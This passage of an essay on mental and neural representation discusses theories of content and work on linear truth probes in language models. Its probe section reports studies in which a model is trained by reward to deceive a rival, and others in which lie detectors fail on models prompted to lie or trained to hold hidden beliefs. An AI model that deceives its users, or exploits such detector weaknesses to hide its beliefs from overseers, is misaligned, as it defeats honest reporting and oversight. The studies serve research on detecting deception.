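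A simplified example with two numbers shows how this can select an input. Let $x$ be the position along the line and $y$ the distance from it. Suppose that a brief pulse of motion evidence adds $(1, 1)$ to the activity, and a pulse of colour evidence for the same target adds $(1, -1)$. Both pulses move the activity one step along the line. In the motion task, let the activity then change according to

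$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y$$

As $y$ shrinks to zero, $x$ changes by the opposite amount, so $x + y$ stays constant. After the motion pulse, the activity goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, two steps along the line. After the colour pulse, it goes from $(1, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$, back where it started. For the colour task, we change the first equation to $dx/dt = -y$, which keeps $x - y$ constant. The activity now ends at $(0, 0)$ after the motion pulse and at $(2, 0)$ after the colour pulse.

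In general, if an input pushes the activity by $b$ in task $c$, the eventual movement along the line is

$$\Delta x = s_c \cdot b$$

where $s_c$ is what Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*. In the example it is $(1, 1)$ for the motion task and $(1, -1)$ for the colour task. In the trained network, it lined up well with the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one. The weights were the same in both tasks. The task signal shifted the activity to a different region of the space, where the same weights had different effects because the units were nonlinear.

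This gives a fixed rule that maps a context and a signal to an effect on the choice. Kaplan's character instead maps a context to a content, so the rule doesn't yet determine what the signal means.

It is also uncertain whether the monkeys' brains use this mechanism. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, confirmed that the prefrontal cortex carries both relevant and irrelevant evidence, but found that the patterns change over the course of a trial, so a single fixed direction for motion is a simplification. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to the original recordings. In the first, only the interactions within the prefrontal cortex differed between the tasks, and in the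 second, only the inputs did. Both fitted about equally well, and much better than a model that allowed neither difference. The cue may therefore alter the inputs, though they remained largely stable even in the second kind of model.

### Shea's theory of content

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) tests a general theory of content against the experiment. Like his account of the ostrich's genes, the theory ties content to correlations that have been useful. On this theory, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system succeeds at its task.

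A system's task, in this sense, is to produce an outcome that it can reach from a range of starting points or in a range of circumstances. Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to survival must also have stabilised the behaviour that leads to it. For the trained monkeys, the outcome is getting juice.

Any state inside the system correlates with many things. Shea selects the correlations that explain the system's success without relying on a further correlation. His example is a frog that snaps at insects. Certain cells in its eye fire when a small black thing passes, and small black things in the frog's habitat are usually edible. The correlation with black things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that black things tend to be food. The correlation with food explains it directly, so that correlation determines what the firing represents.

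He also offers a fallible test, which is to consider how much the system's success would change if one of the correlations became more or less reliable while everything else stayed fixed. The correlation that makes the most difference is a good candidate for the content. The frog would eat better if its cells responded more reliably to food, but would gain less if they responded more reliably to black specks of every kind.

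The theory allows a state to have more than one consumer and a different content for each. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has a reflex that steadies it when something presses on its front. When the worm pushes itself forward, the signal that drives the movement also turns off the reflex. The signal therefore has two contents, an instruction to the muscles to move and information for the reflex that the worm is moving.

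A brain signal can be used differently in different tasks and still have the same content. People can judge roughly how many objects they see or how many tones they hear, and activity in one part of the parietal cortex seems to register the number in both cases. Suppose that someone learns to report the number of objects by pressing a button and the number of tones by moving a slider. Shea prefers to say that the activity always means a number and that a separate state represents the kind of item, rather than that the activity means a number of objects on some occasions and a number of tones on others. Shea's account explains more easily how people can compare the number of tones with the number of objects. It also extends to new cases, since if the activity rises regularly with number, it can represent seven for someone who never encountered seven items in training.

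He interprets the monkeys' brain activity in the same way. On his account, one state represents whether colour or motion will bring the reward, and other states represent the majority colour and the main direction of motion. He rejects the view that the activity represents only colour during the colour task, because this overlooks the difference the motion signal makes in the motion task.

### Whether the ignored signal still means "moving left"

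The result of Shea's test depends on which trials we count. Over both tasks together, a more reliable motion signal would earn the monkey more juice. On colour trials alone, it would earn no extra juice and might even reduce the amount slightly, since irrelevant motion slightly biased the monkeys' choices. The monkey also doesn't need to keep the motion evidence in reserve, because the cue appears before the dots.

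There is still good reason to count all the trials, because the same population of cells takes part in both tasks and rewards in both have shaped it. A fuel gauge that reads half full still means that the tank is half full when the driver ignores it, because its connection to the tank hasn't changed and the driver could use it later. The comparison is imperfect, since a manufacturer decided what the gauge means. In the trained network, the irrelevant signal also moves the activity along the line, and the network then reverses the movement. Describing the signal as evidence about motion helps explain what the network is cancelling.

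The signal could also mean "the motion favours the left-hand target", which is harder to rule out. In the motion task, dots that drift left always favour the left-hand target, so the two readings are true in the same cases. The colour results show why the difference matters. The colour direction that Mante and colleagues report distinguishes dots whose colour matches one target from dots whose colour matches the other. It doesn't track whether the majority colour is red or green, which is what Shea says the states represent.

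Researchers could separate the two readings for motion by rewarding the monkeys, on some trials, for looking in the direction opposite to the dots' motion. If the signal followed the dots, "moving left" would be the better reading. If it followed the correct target, "favours the left-hand target" would be better.

Shea also says that evidence builds up along the colour and motion dimensions. In the recordings only the choice signal built up, so the motion signal can mean at most that the dots are moving left now, not that they have mostly moved left so far. He accepts that some differences between interpretations of a signal will never be settled. The monkey's success doesn't favour "most of the dots are red" over "the moving surface in the middle of the screen is mostly red", and he thinks a theory of content shouldn't posit a fact to decide between them.

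The mechanism that reads the signal in the monkeys is less certain, because Mante and colleagues delivered their pulses only to the artificial network. To test it directly, someone would have to push a monkey's prefrontal activity along the motion direction and see whether the monkey's choices changed in the motion task but not in the colour task.

### Details that the neurons do not carry

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that talk of neural codes is often misleading. When researchers report that a cell encodes something, the relation usually holds only under particular experimental conditions, which the cell's activity does not indicate. Suppose that a cell fires 20 times a second for a vertical bar and 10 times for a slanted one, and that dimming the display halves both rates. An experimenter who knows the brightness can work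 out the angle from the rate, but another brain area that received only the spikes could not tell a bright slanted bar from a dim vertical one.

Brette (2019) gives further examples in *Neural coding*, a response to his commentators. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to different features depending on the animal's task. Many sensory cells also adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Some researchers say that adaptation lets a cell transmit more information, but Brette replies that this is true only for someone who knows how the code has changed. The experimenter knows, but researchers would have to show that the rest of the brain corrects for the change in exactly the right way.

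He also describes a case in which an easily read code misled researchers for decades. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in loudness between their ears. Researchers believed that cells in the lateral superior olive, part of the brainstem, encoded this difference in their firing rates. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues found that earlier researchers had mistakenly recorded local cells instead of the ones that send signals to other areas. The latter fire only briefly.

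This objection does not depend on the myth of the self-contained code, because a critic can agree that a signal leaves most things out and still ask how the missing details reach whatever uses it. Part of the answer for the monkeys' motion signal is that the same population of neurons also carries the cue, and in the trained network the cue changes what the motion signal does. But the experiment varied only the direction and strength of the evidence, so it doesn't show whether the signal would mean the same thing if the dots were dimmer or moved faster.

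Brette also doubts that experiments on single components reveal how a system works. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and a latecomer who starts arriving early finds one too. Observation and intervention both suggest that arriving early solves the parking problem, but if everyone arrives earlier, two people still can't park. A stimulation experiment on the monkeys could mislead in the same way if other cells compensated for the change.

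### Replies to Brette

In one of the 27 commentaries published with the original article, David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied that simple encoding relations between pairs of elements are compatible with a system with circular causation. Brette answers with the example of three gears. Any two can turn together, but if each meshes with both of the others, none can move. The example shows that knowing how each pair behaves isn't enough to explain the whole system, but Barack and Jaegle could accept this and still hold that the relations between pairs are part of the explanation.

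Lee de-Wit and colleagues conceded that neuroscientists too often report what an experimenter can decode, and proposed asking what the brain could decode. Brette objects that brains don't literally decode anything, since they don't turn spikes back into angles and colours. That is true, but a signal can be useful without being decoded. For example, the trained network's state moves along the line by an amount that depends on the motion of the dots, which is enough for the network to make the right choice without ever reconstructing that motion.

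Randy Gallistel defended codes by arguing that an animal that steers by the sun must subtract the sun's current direction from the course it wants, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette replies that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts as if it did the subtraction. This is a strong objection to inferring a code from behaviour alone, but a weaker one to the work of Mante and colleagues, who found signals for motion and colour by recording brain activity. Still, the uncertainty about the mechanism shows that even good recordings can fit more than one account.

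Other commentators partly agreed with Brette. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argued that coding is not enough to guide the building of an AI that pursues goals in a complex, changing environment.

The replies do not undermine Brette's demand about experimental details. Anyone who reports a code should show that the relation holds under ordinary changes in conditions, or that the system can allow for them. Brette objects to treating representations as things that the brain stores and reads, not to representation as such. He would rather describe representations as processes through which an animal anticipates what might happen.

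### The Watt governor

Van Gelder raised a different doubt in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the valve that admits steam. The engine slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

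It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. But van Gelder pointed to the equation for the angle $\theta$:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ depends on the gearing, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The speed affects how the angle accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine the angle. If the engine runs steadily and fast enough to lift the arms, they settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$, so each speed has its own angle. While the speed is changing, the same angle can occur at different speeds, and the angle is also changing the speed through the valve.

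Van Gelder thought the idea of one thing representing another was too simple to describe two things that continuously affect each other. If brains and their surroundings are related in this way, he wrote, a system's internal operation may be "so subtle and complex as to defy description in representational terms".

Clark replies that the argument doesn't apply to his strong stand-ins, which still work when the thing they stand for is absent. The governor's arms are at most a weak stand-in, because they control the valve only while the engine drives them. Clark thinks a major reason for positing inner representations was to explain how people deal with absent things. His examples are planning next year's holiday and counting the windows of an old house from memory.

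An opponent can answer that such feats are rare and that most intelligent behaviour is like windsurfing, in which the rider and the sail constantly affect each other. Clark agrees that real-time interaction came first, but he expects it to share mechanisms with thought about absent things, as the proposed emulator for reaching would. Brette gives the example of a cat, which can turn its eyes towards the source of a click lasting a tenth of a millisecond. The sound ends before the eyes move, so continuous feedback from it can't guide them.

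The monkeys' choice signal is a modest example of a strong stand-in, because it lasts after the dots disappear, while the monkey waits up to a second and a half to move its eyes. But it might stand for either the evidence the monkey has seen or the eye movement it is about to make. The motion signal fades too soon to be a strong stand-in. In the colour task it barely meets even the weak condition, because it carries information about the dots but has little effect on the choice.

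Clark's reply therefore leaves weak stand-ins open to van Gelder's challenge. When a state works only while the world is driving it, equations for the state and the world together may explain everything the state does. But van Gelder allowed that there might be unfamiliar kinds of internal representation, and that the study of dynamical systems could help to find them. The line attractor fits this description well, because Mante and colleagues discovered it by analysing how a network's activity changes over time, and the position on it is a record of the evidence.

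### Content as a gloss

Egan accepts that scientists have good reasons to talk about content, but thinks that most of this talk is not part of their theories of how the mind works. She distinguishes *mathematical content* from *cognitive content*. David Marr's 1982 theory of vision includes a filter that computes a certain function of the light intensities in an image. The theory identifies the filter by that function, and the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently. In one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A mariner could do the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

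The mathematical description leaves out hands, targets and treasure. Researchers add them to connect the calculation with the ability they want to explain. Egan calls this cognitive content a gloss and holds that the choice depends partly on the purpose of the explanation.

In the mathematical description of the monkeys, a network adds up one of two inputs and cancels the other, depending on a third. This description would be just as true if the inputs came from microphones. "Moving left" is an interpretation added to explain how the monkey gets its juice. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the signal still means "moving left" in the colour task. A researcher has good reason to mention motion when explaining how the monkey resists distraction, but can leave it out when explaining only how the monkey judges colour.

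Shea disagrees. He holds that content depends on which correlations causally explain the system's success, and that these causal relations are the same whatever anyone wants to explain. In practice, the two views agree on much. Both rule out reading the leftward signal as "moving right", because that reading would leave the monkey's success on motion trials unexplained.

They differ on the colour trials, where the answer depends on whether the monkey has one task with a cue or two separate tasks. It is hard to think of a measurement that would decide this. The reason for counting all the trials together was that doing so better explains how the network works, and Egan can accept that reason without agreeing that it reveals a further fact about the signal.

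## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

The monkeys' motion signal still tracked the dots in the colour task, though it had almost no effect on the choice. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less stable signal in a language model. A direction that separated factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation ranked many of the same answers in the wrong order by the end.

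Researchers at Google DeepMind worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, to find the direction. The probe was linear, so its score for an answer depends only on how far the activations lie along one direction.

### Training the probe

The training data were yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" The factual answer was "yes" as often as "no", so the probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

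The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if it had already given that answer, and recorded its activations at the answer word. They could therefore measure how the network processes an answer it would never have produced. They used 90 per cent of the questions to train the probe to tell factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for testing.

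They summarize the results in a *margin score*. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $a^+$ be the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

For example, if the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 for the question about sound in space, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank the answers backwards, though not necessarily for every question.

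### Opposite day

The first version of the probe failed a simple test. In a short prompt, the user declares that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the assistant says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The declaration alone greatly reduced the margin for unrelated science questions, and after the examples it was negative. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

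Developers train models like Gemma to answer factually, so in an ordinary exchange the factual answer is also the expected one. A probe trained only on ordinary exchanges could therefore learn to detect either factual answers or expected ones. On opposite day the expected answer is false, and the probe's output tracked the expected answer.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelling the answers by whether they were factual. The expected answer was then factual in only half the contexts, so tracking the expected answer no longer helped the probe. They used this second probe, trained on the larger set, for the conversations that follow.

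### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma, as though it had produced the assistant's side of them. The first, from earlier work by Murray Shanahan and Beth Singler, is about whether the assistant is conscious. In the second, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points the researchers tested general questions and questions on the conversation's own topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.)

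The margin for general questions stayed roughly constant in both conversations, while the margin for questions on the topic went from positive to negative. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

The researchers chose which of Gemma's layers to analyse partly by how well the probe did on general questions after these same conversations. This choice biases the results towards stability on general questions, but the pattern was much the same in the other layers where the probe worked.

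Gemma's own answers changed as well. The table gives the percentage that were factual.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

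After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question on that topic wrong but still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly. The percentages for consciousness are consistent with a set of 22 questions, in which case each answer counts for about 4.5 percentage points. Marking "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" also takes a side in a philosophical dispute. The chakra conversation is the better test because its claims are less ambiguous.

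### Debates, stories and corrections

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for the consciousness questions swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the role the model is playing at each moment, and it is hard to see it as Gemma changing its mind.

Stories had much less effect. The researchers used conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant provides one. A story about a civilization inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test moved the margin somewhat more, but much less than the conversation about consciousness did.

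The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks the assistant to review its replies and the assistant criticizes them. The margin for the chakra questions shifted substantially back towards the factual answers but did not become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

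The version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights showed similar but weaker reversals. The version with 4 billion showed little change, possibly because it was worse at using a long context.

### What steering did

All these measurements come from activations at the answer word, when the answer is already in the text, so they can't show whether the factuality direction helps produce answers. For a causal test, the researchers fitted a different direction at the position just before the answer. This direction predicted whether Gemma would answer "yes", and the researchers steered the model by pushing its activations along it.

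With no earlier conversation, the push made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the consciousness conversation. An engineer who tested the intervention only on that conversation would have missed the reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the steering results do not establish the causal role of the states they probed earlier. They also studied few conversations and concepts, and do not know the mechanism behind the changes. Even asking a test question might alter the role the model is playing.

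### Three readings of the reversal

There are at least three ways to understand what the direction means.

1. *It never meant "true".* The direction tracks some other property, such as compliance with instructions, that coincided with truth in the training questions. A probe with better training data should then keep factual and non-factual answers apart all the way through the chakra conversation.
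2. *It has a stable character.* The direction marks what is true according to the current role. Someone who knows what a role accepts should then be able to predict the probe's scores in a new conversation.
3. *It has no definite content.* The scores depend on so many features of the context that no usable rule connects them with a meaning. Irrelevant text should then change them, and a rule that fits some conversations should fail in others.

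The first two overlap, because a direction that marks what the current role accepts never simply marked truth. In ordinary exchanges the role is a helpful assistant whose views are mostly correct, so the training questions would hardly distinguish what the role accepts from what is true.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Probes for truth had failed in simpler settings. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on true and false statements that contained almost no negations. On scientific statements, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On similar statements with a "not" added, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 per cent.

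They argue that better data can reduce this problem but not remove it. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to share other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that had learned to detect "true and commonly believed" would pass every test that used statements of this kind.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how completely a probe can mislead when two quantities coincide in its training data. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived the rival every time. A probe for the true bit, fitted only to conversations with the ally, could equally well have learned the answer the game prescribes, because the two are always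 the same in those conversations.

With the rival they are opposites. The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5 and complete reversal gives 0. With the rival, the probe scored 0.006. A second probe, which Jayabahu fitted to conversations with both the ally and the rival, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A reversed probe therefore doesn't show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. The result is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the bit is in the prompt and the second probe may just have found a copy of it.

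The closest comparison with the chakra result is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), in which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B. They had models play fifteen characters who deny established facts, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They then placed the correct answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt. One earlier probe, built by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be untruthful, had an AUROC of 0.982 on Gemma when the two answers followed different prompts and 0.201 when they followed the same one.

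Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions. In one test, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Most earlier probes scored the wrong answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts together with cases in which the prompt requires a false answer. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored 0.945 with different prompts and 0.900 with the same prompt.

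This shows that another direction in the same model can separate facts from falsehoods while the model plays a character who denies the facts, which supports the view that the chakra direction never meant "true". But Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their second probe on demands for false answers, and it still reversed. The two studies used different questions and read the activations at different words, and von Klinski and colleagues used only single exchanges rather than longer conversations. An obvious next step would be to run the newer probe on the chakra conversation.

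### True according to the role

The idea that the direction follows the current role explains most of the results in the conversations. Scores for general facts stay stable because someone who believes in chakras has no reason to think that sound travels through a vacuum. In the debate, the scores alternate because the roles do. A story has little effect because its author doesn't have to believe it, and self-criticism moves the scores back because a critic rejects the earlier claims.

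Part of the effect might instead come from a change in what the questions mean. In "Do you experience qualia?", the word "you" works like Kaplan's "I", and in a role-play it may refer to the character. "Yes" could then be true of the character, and the direction could mean "true" throughout. The identity questions fit this explanation, since accuracy on them fell from 90 to 63.3 per cent after the chakra conversation. The explanation would not account for a reversal on questions about chakras, which do not refer to the assistant.

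Research on how truth directions arise gives the role reading some indirect support. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that networks learn these directions because false statements tend to occur together, so a network that detects falsehood early in a text can predict the rest a little better. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09 per cent of the events mentioned as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent.

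They reproduced the effect in a one-layer network. Each training sequence gave an attribute for each of two subjects, such as a country's capital. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The network first memorized the correct attributes and later learned to compare them with the ones in the text. When a memorized attribute matches the one in the text, the two partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales every vector to a standard length, which makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true statement. A linear probe can detect the difference.

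A direction that arose in exactly this way would mark a mismatch with what the network has memorized. "I am a god" would still be a mismatch at the end of the chakra conversation, so the mechanism explains why the direction exists but not why it reverses. But the falsehoods in these sequences were random, while people who believe in chakras agree on many things. A network trained on their writing could predict it better by representing what they accept as true.

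Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a rule for how a role takes over. Let $c$ be a persona, $c'$ its absence and $x$ the text so far. They treat the text as evidence about which persona applies, so that by Bayes' theorem

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

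The first term on the right is the model's initial leaning, which steering changes, and the second is the evidence from the text. If a persona's initial odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, its probability is about 11 per cent after seven examples, 51 per cent after ten and 89 per cent after thirteen. In the real fits each further example adds less evidence, but the change is still abrupt.

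They tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 example answers from personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The rule therefore predicts behaviour from context in new cases, although these are close to the cases used to fit it.

In this formula, steering adds the same amount whatever the text says. This seems to conflict with the finding that steering had a different effect after the chakra conversation. Both results may hold, because Bigelow and colleagues derived each steering direction from the persona they were testing, while Lampinen and colleagues derived theirs from general questions. If so, the formula describes how a model adopts one persona, and it doesn't establish that a factuality direction keeps the same meaning across personas.

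Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide the most direct evidence against the role reading in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe to score false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that an aether carries light waves. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it speak convincingly as the figure but raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05.

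If the direction meant "true according to the role", Darwin's mistakes should have scored about as high as his correct beliefs. They scored lower, but still higher than false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected, so the role had some influence. A more thorough method of character training moved their scores by 0.124. The largest shift, 0.28, was for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities. It came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

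Perhaps a prompt to play Darwin works like a request for a story because the pretence is explicit, whereas the chakra conversation never announces a role. That would reconcile the two studies, but it would mean that the direction marks what is true according to the current role only when nothing in the text shows that the role is a pretence. Nobody has tested this narrower rule on new conversations.

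### Scores that irrelevant text can change

A meaningful truth direction should respond to relevant context. If a text says that four children are playing in water, "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes respond this way. One probe for Llama 2 7B, trained on science statements without supporting context, gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them.

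But unrelated premises, and even strings of random characters, typically changed this probe's output by about as much as relevant premises did. Probes trained with premises present made smaller errors of this kind, roughly half the size of the effect of relevant premises. Some of the apparent shift in meaning may therefore be a general disturbance from having any text before the question. This can't explain the debate, where the scores swung with the speaker, but it might explain why the margin on the general questions shrank after the assistant criticized itself.

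Schouten and colleagues also ran a causal test of a kind that is missing for the chakra direction. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations for a premise towards "false" along the probe's direction. Statements that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and statements that contradicted it became more probable. Later computation therefore seems to use the premise's position on the direction, which is evidence that such directions have some content. Levinstein and Herrmann hold that one condition for a representation is that the system uses it. They compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but he neither believes them nor acts on them.

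Other results suggest that no simple rule covers every context. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts in which the model plays a character like Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13 and is free to say so or not. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe they had trained on plain facts scored 0.000, so it ranked every answer that fitted the character's belief above every correct one, as the role reading predicts. But with the fifteen characters who deny established facts, the same probe scored 0.668 and so favoured the correct answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe favoured the correct answers in Nora's case too.

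Changes in training can also make probes less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on thirteen models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, which they verified from the models' written reasoning. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trace part of the difficulty to methods that treat each word in a text separately. They show that training a sparse autoencoder amounts to assuming that the features active at one word are independent of those at earlier words, and that the number of active features follows the same pattern throughout the text. In the language models they examined, activations became more complex as a text went on, and the previous 500 words or word pieces accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in the current vector.

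This dependence on earlier text doesn't by itself show that meanings change. The temperature at noon is largely predictable from the temperature at eleven, yet a thermometer reading means the same thing at both times. The chakra result is stronger evidence of a change in meaning because the probe's ranking of the same answers reverses.

Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits each activation vector into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. A role persists across sentences, so it ought to appear mainly in the predictable part. Researchers could look for it there and use it to predict, before running the probe, which answers will switch sides along the factuality direction in a new conversation. A good test would be to have the model play a character who sells chakra healing but privately thinks it is a fraud. If the direction marks what is true according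 to the role, the probe should classify the seller's private opinion as factual, not the sales talk.

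## Symbols that get their meaning from the prompt

It is hard to test whether a factuality direction follows a rule, because nobody can say exactly what a role such as a spiritual guide accepts as true. Letters in algebra are simpler, since the prompt itself can fix what each one stands for:

```
Line 1: k = 3, m = 5
Line 2: k = 5, m = 3
In line 2, k + 1 =
```

The answer is 6. To get it, a language model has to track which number goes with which letter in each line, then use the pairing from line 2. The model's starting vector for k can't distinguish the lines, because it is the same in both. Recording that the prompt contains k, m, 3 and 5 is not enough either, because both lines contain all four. The letter k has no meaning here apart from its context, but in line 2 it stands for 5, and reading it as 3 is a mistake.

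### Arithmetic with letters that change their values

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a task in which every letter, like k, gets its meaning from the prompt (*In-Context Algebra*). The task uses *groups*, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two, such as addition on a clock face. On a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, adding 1 and 2 gives 0. Every group has an *identity*, an element that leaves the others unchanged when combined with them, as 0 does here.

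For each training sequence, a program picked one or more groups with between 3 and 10 elements, assigned the elements at random to a stock of 16 letters, and wrote out 200 facts such as "bc = a". The network received the facts but not the assignment. The next sequence used a new assignment, so the same question could have a different answer. With the three-hour clock, for example:

| | a | b | c | Answer to "bb =" |
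|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 | c |
| Another sequence | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |

By the end of a sequence, about 90 per cent of questions repeat an earlier fact, so a network can do well by copying. Todd and colleagues therefore also used questions that had not appeared earlier in either order. Given enough facts, their main network, which had four layers, still answered almost all of these questions correctly. It did about as well on groups of eight elements that were missing from its training. A four-layer network reached 99.4 per cent accuracy with vectors of 1,024 numbers, but only 13.3 per cent with vectors of 128.

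The researchers then looked for the methods behind these answers.

- *Copying.* One attention head finds an earlier statement of the same fact and copies its answer. If the sequence contains only the reversed fact, "cb" instead of "bc", the head copies that, although in some groups the order matters and the answer is then wrong. When the researchers transplanted this head's output into sequences where copying was impossible, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08.
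- *Recognizing the identity.* If a question contains the identity, the answer is the other letter. One head favours both letters in the question, and the copying head then suppresses the letter that earlier facts reveal as the identity.
- *Elimination.* Combining b with different letters always gives different results, as in a row of a sudoku. In the first sequence above, "ba = b" and "bb = c" leave only a as the answer to "bc".

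The activations just before the answer also separate questions that contain the identity from those that don't, whichever letter is the identity and whatever the group. When the researchers shifted the activations for a question without the identity towards those for questions with it, the network favoured both letters in the question about equally, as if one of them were the identity. For elimination, they found a part of the activations that carries the list of candidates, and copied it from one sequence into another without changing the record of excluded letters. In 99.8 per cent of cases, the network gave the answer that follows from combining the new candidates with the original exclusions. The researchers had searched for a part with this effect, so the result shows that such a part exists, but not that the network uses nothing else.

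The network was much worse at chaining facts. Its accuracy was about 60 per cent on questions it could answer by combining three earlier facts but not by copying. So it does not work out everything the facts imply.

The facts also determine less than my table suggests. In the first sequence, every fact stays true if we let b be 2 and c be 1. For example, "bb = c" then means that 2 and 2 make 1, which is correct on a three-hour clock. The sequence establishes that a is 0, but not whether b is 1 or 2. Still, b has a definite place in a pattern of facts, and that is enough to answer every question about it.

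### Familiar words on an arbitrary map

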